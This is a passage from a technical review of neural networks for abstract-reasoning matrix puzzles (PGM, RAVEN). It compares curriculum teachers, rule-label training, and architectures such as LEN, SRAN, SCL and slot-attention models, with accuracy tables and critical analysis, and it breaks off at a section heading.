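where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. The actor's weights then shift in the direction that raises *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)). Both networks learn from a stored record of earlier cycles as well as the latest one.

The categories describe the rules but not the distracting attributes, so the teacher can increase the share of size puzzles but can't select size puzzles with fewer random attributes. Any effect on distraction must therefore be indirect. Perhaps when half a batch is about size, many puzzles push the student's weights towards comparing sizes, while the effects of random shades and positions differ from puzzle to puzzle and partly cancel out. In an evenly mixed batch, size is relevant to a few puzzles and is noise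 in many of the others.

Zheng and colleagues also do not specify how many categories they used, or which category a puzzle with several rules belongs to. A PGM puzzle can contain up to four of the 29 possible triples, and a RAVEN puzzle has four or eight rules.

### The Logic Embedding Network

The student can be any network that solves matrix puzzles. Zheng and colleagues designed the Logic Embedding Network (LEN) for the purpose. Like WReN, it turns each picture into a vector and computes a score for each choice, but it compares panels in threes instead of pairs:

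*s*ₖ = *f* ( Σ *g*₁(*a*, *b*, *c*, *z*) + Σ *g*₂(*a*, *b*, *c*, *z*) )

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the vectors of three different panels from the eight context panels and choice *k*. The first sum covers the triples that form a row or a column, and the second covers all other triples. The vector *z* summarises the whole context, and *f*, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are small trained networks.

Nine panels can form 84 triples, of which six are rows or columns, and two of those six include the choice. A relation such as AND involves a whole row, so *g*₁ can check it in one step, whereas WReN has to reconstruct it from pairs. Because *g*₁ has its own weights, it can also specialise in rows and columns without processing the other 78 triples.

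Zheng and colleagues intend *g*₂ for rules that do not depend on order, such as every picture containing the same shape. PGM's rules all run along rows or down columns, so the 78 extra triples may not help. Testing a version of LEN without them would settle this, but the paper does not include one.

LEN scored 68.1% on the neutral version of PGM, compared with 62.8% for WReN in the same table. A small part of this advantage may come from the summary vector *z*, which in practice seems to have been computed from the answer choices as well as the context.

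A two-stream version, T-LEN, reached 70.3%. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the rules for shapes and the rules for lines had few patterns in common, so they gave each kind of object its own copy of the network and combined the two before the final prediction. They do not explain how each copy comes to specialise in its kind of object. They tested T-LEN only on PGM because RAVEN's puzzles have no background lines.

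### Rule labels as a training target

The teacher uses the rule categories to choose puzzles, but the student never receives them. Training the student to predict the rules as well as the answer uses the same information more directly. This extra training raised WReN's accuracy on PGM from 62.6% to 76.9%.

Barrett and colleagues encode a puzzle's rules as a string of 12 zeros and ones. The digits stand, in order, for shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. A progression on the colour of shapes becomes 101000010000, and a progression on their number becomes 100100010000. A puzzle with both rules gets the string 101100010000, which has a 1 wherever either rule's string has a 1.

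The network has an extra output for each of the 12 positions, and the training loss becomes

total loss = answer loss + *β* × label loss

with *β* set to 10. The network receives only pictures when it is tested, so the labels affect what it learns but give it no help with a test puzzle. When WReN predicted the whole string correctly, it solved 87.4% of the puzzles, compared with 34.8% when it made a mistake.

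Rule labels counter distraction more directly than the teacher does. If the colour of the shapes varies at random and the only rule is about their size, the label has a 1 for size and a 0 for colour. The label therefore identifies the relevant attribute in each puzzle, which the correct answer alone does not.

How much labels help depends on the network. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list an increase from 66.7% to 89.6% for MXGNet, which represents the panels and their relations as a graph. SCL, which already reached 85.6% without labels, gained only 1.5 points. Labels seem to help most when a network has trouble inferring the rules from the answers.

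The same technique lowered accuracy on RAVEN. LEN's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.4% when Zheng and colleagues added rule labels, and several other groups also found that labels reduced accuracy on RAVEN and its corrected versions. Małkiński and Mańdziuk overcame this problem with a "sparse" encoding based on one-hot vectors, in which each position stands for a single possibility, presumably a complete rule such as "progression on size".

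The original encoding does not record which relation applies to which attribute. For example, a puzzle with a progression on size and a constant colour has the same string as one with a progression on colour and a constant size. Training a network to produce the same output for both could lead it to discard the distinction it needs to choose an answer.

This rarely matters on PGM, where puzzles average 1.37 rules, so at least 63% have just one. RAVEN averages 6.29 rules, and every puzzle has rules for type, size and colour, so those three positions would always contain a 1. The positions for the relations would be only slightly more informative. If each rule were equally likely to use any of RAVEN's four relations, a given relation would appear in 68% of puzzles with four rules and 90% of puzzles with eight. The results on PGM fit this explanation, since SCL scored 87.1% with either encoding.

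RAVEN's shortcut may also have contributed to LEN's loss, because a network can pick the answer with the most common features among the choices without using the rules. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, however, since labels also hurt performance on the corrected datasets.

### The teacher and rule labels on PGM

Zheng and colleagues tested the teacher and the labels separately and together. The table gives test accuracy on the neutral version of PGM, in per cent.

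| Student | Answers only | With teacher | With labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 62.8 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| LEN | 68.1 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| T-LEN | 70.3 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 88.9 |

The teacher raised accuracy for all three students, by 6.1 points for WReN, 11.7 for LEN and 14.8 for T-LEN. Rule labels added between 12.8 and 14.2 points, which was more than the teacher added for WReN and LEN and slightly less for T-LEN.

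The benefits of the two methods partly overlap. For T-LEN, the teacher alone left about 50% of the original errors and the labels alone left about 54%. If the methods had acted independently, using both would have left about 27% of the errors, for an accuracy of 92.0%, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%. The same calculation predicts 88.8% for LEN and 79.6% for WReN, and both scored lower. The overlap would make sense if both methods help the student work out which attribute follows the rule, but it could also arise because the remaining puzzles are hard for other reasons.

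The teacher still helped students that already had labels, raising accuracy by 2.2 points for WReN, 3.5 for LEN and 4.8 for T-LEN, and T-LEN made 30% fewer errors. With 200,000 test puzzles, sampling error is far too small to explain these gains. But Zheng and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The WReN figures are less reliable than the others because the scores without the teacher are published results, while the scores with it come from Zheng and colleagues' own experiments. If their copy of WReN was weaker than the original, the teacher may have helped it more than the table suggests.

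The paper's headline improvement of 13.3 points on PGM is the difference between T-LEN with both methods (88.9%) and WReN with labels (75.6%). Replacing WReN with T-LEN accounts for 8.5 of these points, and the teacher accounts for the other 4.8.

### The teacher on RAVEN

On RAVEN, the teacher raised LEN's average accuracy from 72.9% to 78.3%. The paper reports an improvement of 18.7 points over the best earlier network, of which LEN accounts for 13.3 without the teacher. The table shows how much the teacher added on each layout.

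| Layout | LEN (%) | LEN with teacher (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in the centre | 80.2 | 82.3 | 2.1 |
| 2×2 grid | 57.5 | 58.5 | 1.0 |
| 3×3 grid | 62.1 | 64.3 | 2.2 |
| Two parts side by side | 73.5 | 87.0 | 13.5 |
| Two parts one above the other | 81.2 | 85.5 | 4.3 |
| Object inside a larger one | 84.4 | 88.9 | 4.5 |
| 2×2 grid inside a larger object | 71.5 | 81.9 | 10.4 |

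This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the teacher mainly reduces distraction. RAVEN's random variation is concentrated in the grids, where the colours and angles of the objects can vary. If the teacher helped the student ignore this variation, the two plain grids should have gained the most. They gained only 1.0 and 2.2 points, while two objects side by side gained 13.5. The grid inside a larger object gained 10.4 points, but the small gains on the plain grids suggest that the grid was not the reason.

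The gains are larger where the shortcut is stronger, averaging 1.8 points on the three layouts with one part and 8.2 on the four with two parts. Adding a second part makes the most common features of the answer set easier to identify, and the LEN that Zheng and colleagues tested seems to have been able to compare the choices. The teacher's reward was accuracy on RAVEN's own validation puzzles, which presumably had the same fault, so the teacher would have favoured any mix of puzzles that helped the student learn the shortcut.

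That explanation is plausible but untested. Layouts with two parts also have twice as many rules, so the choice of training puzzles may matter more for them. Training LEN with the teacher on I-RAVEN would help distinguish the two explanations, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk list no such result.

### Other ways of selecting puzzles

Zheng and colleagues also combined LEN with six earlier methods for ordering, selecting or weighting training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

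| Method | Examples it favours | PGM | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 68.1 | 72.9 |
| Curriculum learning | Easy ones first | 63.3 | Not reported |
| Self-paced learning | Those with a low loss | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| Hard example mining | Those with a high loss | 60.7 | 72.4 |
| Learning to Teach | Those selected by a trained teacher | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Focal loss | Those with a low probability for the correct answer | 66.2 | 75.6 |
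| MentorNet-PD | Those whose labels are probably correct | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues' teacher | Rule categories, in changing proportions | 79.8 | 78.3 |

All six earlier methods did worse than ordinary training on PGM, and three of the five tested on RAVEN did worse there too. Some of them, such as self-paced learning and MentorNet, are designed to avoid examples with wrong labels. Generated matrix puzzles do not have this problem, because the program that draws each puzzle also sets its correct answer.

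A puzzle's loss is a poor guide to what the network needs to learn. A high loss could come from an unfamiliar relation, several rules or many distracting attributes. If the loss is low, the network may have already mastered the rule, and more puzzles of the same kind would teach it little.

Learning to Teach is the closest relative of FRAR. In the version that Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, tested, batches arrive in random order, and a teacher trained by reinforcement learning decides whether to keep or drop each example. The reward depends on how soon the student reaches a set accuracy:

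*r* = −log(*i* / *T*′)

where *i* is the number of the first batch after which the student exceeds that accuracy, and *T*′ is the maximum number of batches. This method is meant to make training faster and reduce the amount of data it needs. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, a teacher trained with a small network on handwritten digits allowed a much larger network to learn to classify photographs satisfactorily from roughly half the training data. Such a method need not raise final accuracy when there is plenty of data and training time.

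Zheng and colleagues attribute their better results to a teacher that takes more account of past training and has more flexible actions. But their teacher also had access to rule categories, and they do not report giving the other methods this information. A fairer test would apply these methods to whole categories, for example by giving a larger share of training to the categories with the highest loss.

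The competing methods may also have been poorly tuned. Most of them become ordinary training at some setting. Self-paced learning does so if its threshold admits every example, and Learning to Teach if its teacher keeps every example. Well-tuned versions should therefore not do much worse than ordinary training, yet self-paced learning scored 10.9 points lower on PGM. Zheng and colleagues do not describe how they tuned these methods or what counted as an easy puzzle in their plain curriculum. The comparison with ordinary training is therefore better evidence for their own teacher than its large lead over the other methods.

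Weak results for curricula are common outside matrix puzzles too. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks on four image datasets. One set of experiments combined 180 schedules with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Like the other two, the random order started with a small set of examples and gradually enlarged it. With the usual training time, none of the three orders gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. Starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

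These experiments used a difficulty score that stayed fixed during training, so they do not rule out a benefit from a teacher that responds to the student. But they suggest that the gain on PGM may come from the teacher speeding up learning. Zheng and colleagues do not report how accuracy changed during training, so it is unclear whether LEN without the teacher would have caught up with longer training.

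### When order helps with irrelevant variation

There is theoretical support for using order against distraction. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, analysed a simple network that sorts inputs into two classes. Only some of the input's features determine the class. In easy examples, the irrelevant features stay at zero, and in hard ones they vary at random. The network's expected accuracy is

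accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin( *R* / √(*T*(*Q*ᵣ + Δ*Q*ᵢ)) )

*Q*ᵣ and *Q*ᵢ measure the size of the network's weights on relevant and irrelevant features. *R* measures how well the network's relevant weights match those of the true rule, *T* is the size of the true weights, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant features.

Suppose the network has learned the relevant weights perfectly but has equally large weights on the irrelevant features. If those features do not vary (Δ = 0), its accuracy is 100%. If they vary as much as the relevant ones (Δ = 1), the expression in the brackets becomes 1/√2 and accuracy falls to 75%, with all the errors caused by the weights on the irrelevant features.

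Easy examples help because they reveal the relevant weights without interference. When the network used each example only once, starting with the easy ones made learning faster but had little effect on final accuracy. The benefit also depended on having many irrelevant features. Saglietti and colleagues point to a similar result in people, who learned to classify cartoon creatures by one feature, such as the length of their horns. Starting with easy examples helped considerably when three quarters of the features were irrelevant, but made no difference when none were.

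When the network could revisit its examples until it stopped improving, the advantage of order vanished. This simple network has a single best set of weights for any set of examples, so it always ends up with the best weights for whatever it trained on last. To preserve what it had learned from the easy examples, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the earlier weights:

penalty = (*γ*₁₂ / 2) ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖²

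*W*₁ is the set of weights after the easy examples, *W*₂ is the current set, and *γ*₁₂ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, starting with easy examples did raise final accuracy. It also helped in a test with photographs, in which a single-layer network had to classify the left-hand picture of a pair and ignore the right-hand one, which the easy examples showed at low contrast.

LEN has many possible solutions, so the order of its training examples could affect the result even without such a penalty. But the theory concerns a curriculum that gradually increases irrelevant variation, whereas Zheng and colleagues' teacher varies the mix of rules. PGM's generator could easily produce the first kind by holding the irrelevant attributes constant at first and then letting more of them vary. The plain curriculum that scored 63.3% may have worked this way, but the paper does not specify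 how difficulty was measured.

### Does the teacher reduce distraction?

The best evidence that the teacher's benefit depends on distracting attributes comes from the four small datasets, where the teacher helped far more when these attributes were present than when they were absent. Zheng and colleagues do not report the same comparison on PGM. Training LEN with and without the teacher on a version of PGM that has no distracting attributes would show whether the 11.7-point gain depends on them.

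As further evidence, they generated eight types of puzzle and plotted the output of LEN's last layer for each puzzle using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Puzzles with the same numbers of relevant and distracting attributes formed clearer clusters when LEN had trained with the teacher. However, a more accurate network may well produce clearer clusters whatever the reason for its accuracy, so the plot doesn't show that the teacher works by reducing distraction.

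A simpler explanation is that the teacher gives the student more practice where it is weak. If LEN was as weak as WReN on puzzles about the size of shapes, a teacher could raise overall accuracy by increasing the share of size puzzles. This would work even if the student's difficulty was recognising small differences in size rather than ignoring irrelevant attributes.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a network without effective guidance on its training order may be completely unable to solve puzzles with very simple rules. Later results contradict this as a general claim. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 85.5% on PGM for Rel-Base, slightly more than T-LEN achieved with the teacher. Rel-Base trained only on the correct answers, without rule labels or a teacher. The puzzles still contained the distracting attributes, so a suitable network can learn to deal with them under ordinary training.

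The method can work with different students, adds no computation after training, and improved results on PGM even when the student already had rule labels. It also raised LEN's accuracy on RAVEN, where rule labels in their original form lowered it, though the shortcut makes that gain hard to interpret. Its main practical drawback is that someone has to supply the rule categories, which is easy for generated puzzles but may not be for other data. Its effect on generalisation is also uncertain. A reviewer of Zheng and colleagues' paper asked for tests on values outside the training range, but the published PGM results cover only the neutral version.

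The experiments also do not establish that the benefit comes from the order of training, because the teacher changes both how many puzzles of each category the student trains on and when. To separate these effects, researchers could record the batches from a successful run with the teacher, then train one group of new students on them in the original order and another group in a random order. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the overall mix of puzzles, and a fixed set of proportions could replace the teacher.

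## Networks built around rows, columns and separate attributes

Random variation in one attribute can interfere with finding a rule on another. Zheng and colleagues' teacher addresses this by changing which puzzles a network trains on, but researchers can also change the network itself. WReN has little protection against such interference. It describes each panel with one vector, which can mix size, shade and position in any way, and it compares panels in pairs whether or not they share a row. Later designs keep the attributes separate, limit the comparisons to rows and columns, or do both.

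### Encoders that separate the attributes

A disentangled representation stores each property of a picture in its own number or small set of numbers. If one number stands for size and another for shade, a random change in shade doesn't affect the size number. A network can then detect a progression in size from the size number alone.

Steenbrugge, Leroux and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations*, tried this on PGM. They replaced WReN's image encoder with the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a few numbers, here 64, and redraws the picture from them. The VAE trains on single panels, without rules or answers, by minimising

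loss = redrawing error + *β* × *D*( *q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*) )

where *q*(*z* | *x*) is the distribution that the encoder gives for the numbers *z* of picture *x*, and *p*(*z*) is a standard normal distribution in which all the numbers are independent. *D* measures how far the first distribution is from the second. A larger *β* makes it costlier to store information and pushes the encoder towards using separate numbers for separate properties. When Steenbrugge and colleagues varied one number and redrew the panel, they usually saw a single change, such as a different shape in one position.

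The redrawing error weights all pixels equally, regardless of the rule. Under a high *β*, the encoder therefore drops small grey shapes first, because leaving them out adds little to the error. It may lose shapes that carry the rule and keep large dark lines that are noise. To reduce this problem, Steenbrugge and colleagues raised *β* gradually from 0.5 to 4, so that the encoder learned the details before the pressure to separate them became strong.

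The resulting network, VAE-WReN, scored 64.2% on the neutral version of PGM, compared with 62.6% for the original WReN. Its advantage was larger on three versions with unfamiliar test puzzles. But the 1.6-point gain on the neutral version is only about a tenth of what WReN gained when Barrett and colleagues removed the distracting attributes. The gain may be small partly because WReN's comparison network still receives all 64 numbers of both panels at once. Even if the encoder puts the noise in separate numbers, the comparison network has to learn to ignore them.

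Judging whether separation helps requires more than one encoder. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained 360 encoders that separated the attributes to widely varying degrees, and ten WReNs on the output of each. They needed to know the true attributes of every picture, so they made their own puzzles, each with six answer choices. In one of their two datasets, a panel has six attributes: the object's shape, size, colour, horizontal position and vertical position, and the background colour. One, two or three of these stay constant along each row and the rest vary at random, so every puzzle has between three and five distracting attributes. Constancy is the only kind of rule, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the attributes that follow it.

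Better separation of attributes was correlated with higher accuracy during the first 20,000 training steps, or about 640,000 puzzles. By 100,000 steps, or 3.2 million puzzles, the correlation was no longer strong, and the accuracy of the redrawn pictures was a better predictor of accuracy on the puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the two datasets, using encoders trained with some supervision, and again found a benefit only when the WReNs had seen few puzzles. Separated attributes therefore seem to make a rule quicker to learn, but a network with enough examples can learn it from mixed attributes. VAE-WReN went through PGM's 1.2 million training puzzles eight times, which may be enough for much of the advantage to disappear.

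The early benefit may come from resisting distraction. Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared five measures of separation. The two that best predicted early accuracy both test how a representation responds when one attribute stays fixed and all the others vary, as happens along a row of these puzzles. However, every puzzle in the study had random attributes, so it is unclear whether separation would have helped just as much without them.

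### Comparing rows and columns

A random attribute can appear to follow a rule in one row but rarely does in two. The Stratified Rule-Aware Network (SRAN), which Hu and colleagues introduced with I-RAVEN, therefore compares two rows to find what they have in common. In their example, the top row has one, two and three circles, which could be a progression or an addition (1 + 2 = 3). The middle row has two, three and five, which fits only the addition. The bottom row starts with two and two, so the missing panel has four.

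SRAN has three image encoders. One receives a single panel, another the three panels of a row, and the last the six panels of two rows. Small networks combine their outputs step by step into one vector that describes the rule the two rows share. For choice *k*, SRAN computes

*g* = *R*(row 1, row 2)

*r*ₖ = ½ [ *R*(row 1, row 3 with *k*) + *R*(row 2, row 3 with *k*) ]

where *R* stands for this whole process. It picks the choice with the largest inner product of *g* and *r*ₖ, so the right choice is the one that makes the third row follow the same rule as the first two. Shades that rise in the top row and fall in the middle row should leave little trace in *g*.

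SRAN scored 60.8% on I-RAVEN and 71.3% on PGM. Hu and colleagues measured the contribution of each encoder by switching off the others. On I-RAVEN, the single-panel encoder alone gave 36.7%, the row encoder 48.7% and the two-row encoder 51.6%. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when they also removed the order of the panels from the single-panel version, which makes sense because progression rules depend on that order.

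RAVEN's rules always run along the rows, so the columns are a possible distraction, and the main version of SRAN ignores them. Adding the columns back lowered accuracy only from 60.8% to 59.6%, so the network could mostly disregard comparisons that carried no rule. Its accuracy was lower on the grid layouts, where the colours of the objects can vary at random. It scored 50.1% on 2×2 grids and 42.4% on 3×3 grids, compared with 78.2% on puzzles with one object in the centre. The greater number of objects could also explain much of this difference.

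On the original RAVEN, SRAN scored 60.7%, almost the same as on I-RAVEN. Hu and colleagues had expected similar scores from a network that relies mainly on the context. The similarity is still a little surprising, because partial knowledge of the rules helps more on I-RAVEN.

MRNet, by Benny and colleagues, also compares whole rows and columns. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, it encodes each panel at three resolutions and has a separate relation network for each resolution, which processes the three panels of a row or column together. Mondal and colleagues point out that this roughly separates larger objects from smaller ones. On PGM, that may help the network separate a rule about small shapes from random lines in the background. It helps less when the rule and the noise affect the same shapes, for example when the shapes follow a progression in size but have random shades.

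MRNet scored 93.4% on PGM and 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR. Its PGM score suggests that a network does not need the 78 extra triples of panels that LEN compares. But the two networks also differ in their image encoders and training loss, so LEN's lower score of 68.1% does not show how much the extra triples affected its accuracy.

### Convolution across the panels

Rel-Base, by Spratley and colleagues, does not treat rows or columns specially. An image encoder turns each of the nine panels of a grid, completed with one answer choice, into a vector. The network stacks the nine vectors, passes them through one-dimensional convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the stack, and then computes a score for that choice.

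The filters slide along the features, not along the panels. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, where it receives the values of a few neighbouring features from all nine panels. If size and shade end up in different parts of the vector, a filter that detects a progression in one can detect it in the other, and only noise in nearby features affects its output at each position. The convolution encourages this arrangement of the vector but does not guarantee it.

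Rel-Base scored 85.5% on PGM and 91.7% on the original RAVEN. It scores each answer choice separately, so it cannot have reached its RAVEN score by comparing the choices. Spratley and colleagues also trained a ResNet that used the same four-layer image encoder and scored choices separately, but received all nine panels at once. It scored 34.5% on RAVEN. The 57-point difference must come from encoding the panels one at a time and then looking for relations among the encodings.

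Networks with this structure still need enough training data. Rel-Base scored 52.2% when trained on a quarter of RAVEN's training puzzles and 24.4% when trained on a tenth. On the much larger PGM, it reached 58.1% after one pass through the training data, more than CoPINet achieved after full training.

### The Scattering Compositional Learner

The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), by Wu and colleagues, goes furthest in separating attributes. It puts an answer choice in the empty cell, and a small image network turns each of the nine panels into 80 numbers. SCL then splits the numbers into groups, applies one shared network to every group, and merges the results. It goes through these three steps twice.

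In the first round, SCL splits each panel's 80 numbers into ten groups of eight. Wu and colleagues intend each group to describe an object or some part of the panel. The shared attribute network processes each group separately, with the same weights, and returns eight numbers meant to represent attributes such as size and colour. SCL then merges the groups back into 80 numbers.

In the second round, SCL takes each of the 80 positions in turn and collects the nine values found there, one from each panel. The shared relationship network receives only these nine values and returns five numbers that describe their pattern:

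*h*ⱼ = *r*(*v*₁ⱼ, *v*₂ⱼ, …, *v*₉ⱼ), for *j* = 1 to 80

*s* = *f*(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*₈₀)

Here *v*ᵢⱼ is value *j* of panel *i*, *r* is the relationship network, and *f* is a final network that turns the 400 merged numbers into a score for the choice.

To see how this handles noise, suppose one position stands for size, which follows a progression, and another stands for shade, which is random.

| Attribute | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 with choice A | Row 3 with choice B |
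|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Shade | 7, 2, 5 | 1, 9, 4 | 6, 7, 2 | 6, 7, 8 |

The function *r* counts the rows in which an attribute's value rises by one at each step. With choice A, the correct answer, *r* is 3 for size and 0 for shade. With choice B, *r* is 2 for size and 1 for shade, because the shades in the third row happen to rise by one at each step. Changing the shades does not affect the results for size.

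The final network, *f*, must still learn to give a point only for a pattern that holds in all three rows. If it simply added the counts, both choices would score 3. Under the stricter rule, choice A scores 1, for size, and choice B scores 0. The separation keeps the noise in its own position, where *f* learns to ignore partial patterns.

If the attributes are not separated, the pattern can disappear. If a panel's vector stored only the sum of size and shade, the top row would be 8, 4, 8 and the middle row 3, 12, 8, with no progression in either. A network that also had the difference between size and shade could recover both attributes, but it would first have to learn how to separate them.

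Sharing the weights also prevents *r* from learning "getting darker" as a separate rule. Because *r* processes size, shade and everything else, it has to learn a progression that works for any attribute, so puzzles about size help it solve puzzles about shade. When Wu and colleagues gave each group its own network instead, accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 95.0% to 12.3%, which is chance level.

The number of groups also matters. SCL scored 12.4% with one group in the first round, 34.5% with four, 95.0% with ten and 88.2% with sixteen. In the second round, on puzzles with a single object, it scored only 57.3% with four positions and 100% with 80, even though these puzzles have just three attributes. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that more positions give more chances for one of them to come to represent an attribute correctly.

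SCL was trained without attribute labels but still learned to represent the attributes. One of its values was close to 5 − 2.5 × size for any object. Wu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the attributes from SCL's values, and it got 99.4% of them right with one object in the centre, 85.8% on 2×2 grids and 79.8% on 3×3 grids. The ten groups seem to separate objects less cleanly when there are many similar ones than when there are only one or two.

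The table compares SCL with the other designs. Małkiński and Mańdziuk took the counts of trainable parameters from the published code.

| Network | Built-in structure | PGM (%) | RAVEN version (%) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAN | Panels, rows and pairs of rows | 71.3 | 60.8 (I-RAVEN) | 44,030,217 |
| MRNet | Rows and columns at three scales | 93.4 | 86.8 (RAVEN-FAIR) | 19,531,841 |
| Rel-Base | Convolution over panel vectors | 85.5 | 91.7 (original) | 1,226,673 |
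| SCL | Shared networks for groups of features | 88.9 | 95.0 (I-RAVEN) | 137,286 |

SCL has about 137,000 parameters, 1/320 as many as SRAN, but scored 34 points higher on I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk conclude that these puzzles require efficient parameter sharing rather than large image encoders. The evidence for this is weaker on PGM, where MRNet outscored SCL with 142 times as many parameters.

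### SCL on puzzles with random attributes

Few attributes vary at random in I-RAVEN, so another experiment by Wu and colleagues is a more direct test of SCL. They generated new versions of four I-RAVEN layouts in which only one or two of each object's three attributes follow a rule and the others vary at random. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained and tested on the same version.

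| Layout | Comparison network, no random attributes | Comparison network, two random per object | SCL, no random attributes | SCL, two random per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object in the centre | 46.0 | 42.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Two parts side by side | 47.6 | 36.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Two parts one above the other | 46.9 | 37.3 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Object inside a larger one | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.2 | 98.9 |

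The comparison network's accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points when two attributes per object became random, while SCL's hardly changed. Wu and colleagues call the comparison network CoPINet in their tables but LEN in the text. The puzzles with random attributes are easier in one respect. If only one attribute of a single object follows a rule, every wrong choice must break that rule, so finding it is enough to solve the puzzle. The comparison network still did worse on these puzzles, which suggests that the random attributes hurt it more than this advantage helped.

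Wu and colleagues then trained the networks on puzzles in which all three attributes follow rules and tested them on puzzles with two random attributes. A network can't learn from such training to ignore random attributes, so any tolerance of them has to come from its design. SCL scored at least 99.0% on three of the layouts but 77.9% on the fourth, in which an object sits inside a larger one. The comparison network scored about 34% to 35% on all four.

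This is the best evidence that separate processing protects a network from distracting attributes, but it covers only pictures with one or two objects. PGM's pictures are more crowded, and shapes often lie on top of lines. SCL made errors on 11% of PGM's puzzles, and Mondal and colleagues suggest that it has trouble separating objects that overlap. If the image network doesn't separate a shape from the line behind it, the later steps may receive a mixture of the two.

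### How much of the format is built in

Mondal and colleagues object that the best of these networks owe their results partly to assumptions about the puzzle's format. SCL assumes that each rule acts on one attribute, independently of the rest, and MRNet has the rows and columns built into its design. People who take Raven's test have to work out this structure themselves, so a high score from a network designed around it is weaker evidence of a general ability to find abstract rules.

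A design can also suit one dataset without anyone intending it. The Multi-Layer Relation Network, which extends WReN by comparing the results of comparisons, is not obviously tailored to a particular dataset. It scored 98.0% on PGM, but 29.8% when Mondal and colleagues trained it on I-RAVEN.

Mondal and colleagues tested the assumption about attributes with analogies between attributes, in which, for example, colour follows a progression in one row and size follows the same progression in another. SCL did worse on these problems than the team's own model, which splits each picture into objects and has no separate channel for each attribute. This result would be expected from SCL's design, because its relationship network receives the nine values of one attribute, and here no single attribute follows the progression in every row. The final network could in principle combine a pattern in the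 first row of one attribute with a pattern in the second row of another, but it would have to learn every such combination separately.

SCL also scored only 70.5% on CLEVR-Matrices, a set of puzzles with three-dimensional objects. This result is weaker evidence about the assumption, because each rule in those puzzles acts on a single attribute. Lighting and object material vary at random, so SCL's small image network may have failed to recognise the attributes.

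The usual reply is that every learner needs some prior structure. Małkiński and Mańdziuk compare these designs to convolutional networks, which assume that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. *DAReN* (2021), which trains a disentangled encoder and a reasoning network together, cites a theorem that no method can learn separate attributes without some assumption about them.

In the SCL example, suppose that size and shade are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Their sum and difference are then independent and normally distributed too, and describe every picture just as completely. Unlabelled pictures alone therefore give an encoder no basis for choosing size and shade over the sum and difference. The rules of the puzzles can provide one. If size stays constant along a row while shade varies, the number for size stays constant too, but the sum and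 difference both change. *DAReN* uses the rules in this way, as weak supervision for its encoder.

The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but not that it has to be as specific as SCL's or MRNet's. A network can learn part of the structure. The graph-based network MXGNet starts with many possible groupings of panels and learns how much weight to give each. Its designers found that single rows and columns were the crucial ones. Rel-Base, which Spratley and colleagues describe as independent of the problem's format, scored within four points of SCL on PGM. Mondal and colleagues offer their model as a more general alternative, but it still receives a label for each panel's row and column.

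How much the stronger assumptions hurt performance depends on the puzzles. Every rule in PGM and RAVEN acts on one attribute and runs along the rows or columns, so on these datasets a network benefits from assuming this structure, with no disadvantage.

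## Networks that split pictures into objects and compare them

SCL's groups of features need not correspond to objects, so it may struggle with PGM's overlapping objects. An object-centric model splits each panel into object representations, then reasons over them. Like MRNet's separate scales, this can separate random background lines from the shapes a rule is about, but it does not remove noise on the shapes themselves.

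### Slot attention

Most of these models use slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It turns a panel into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and needs no labels showing where the objects are. Mondal and colleagues use nine slots per panel for I-RAVEN and 16 for PGM, to match the largest number of objects a panel can contain.

An ordinary image network first produces a feature vector for each location in the panel and adds information about the location's position. The slots start with random values drawn around a learned mean. The method then repeats three steps, usually for three rounds:

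1. It computes a match score *s*ₙₖ between each location *n* and each slot *k*. The score is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.
2. At each location, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: *a*ₙₖ = exp(*s*ₙₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ₙⱼ).
3. It averages the features of all locations for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares, and a small recurrent network updates the slot with this average.

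The slots compete for each location because a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Suppose there are two slots, and a location inside a triangle has match scores of 1 and 0.5. The first slot gets 62% of the location and the second gets 38%. The update makes the first slot more like the triangle, so the scores in the next round might be 3 and 0, which would give the first slot 95%.

During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks the part of the panel the slot covers. The decoder combines these pictures into a copy of the panel, and training reduces the difference between the copy and the original. Each slot holds only 32 or 64 numbers, which is presumably why giving each object its own slot is the easiest way to redraw the panel.

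### Rel-AIR

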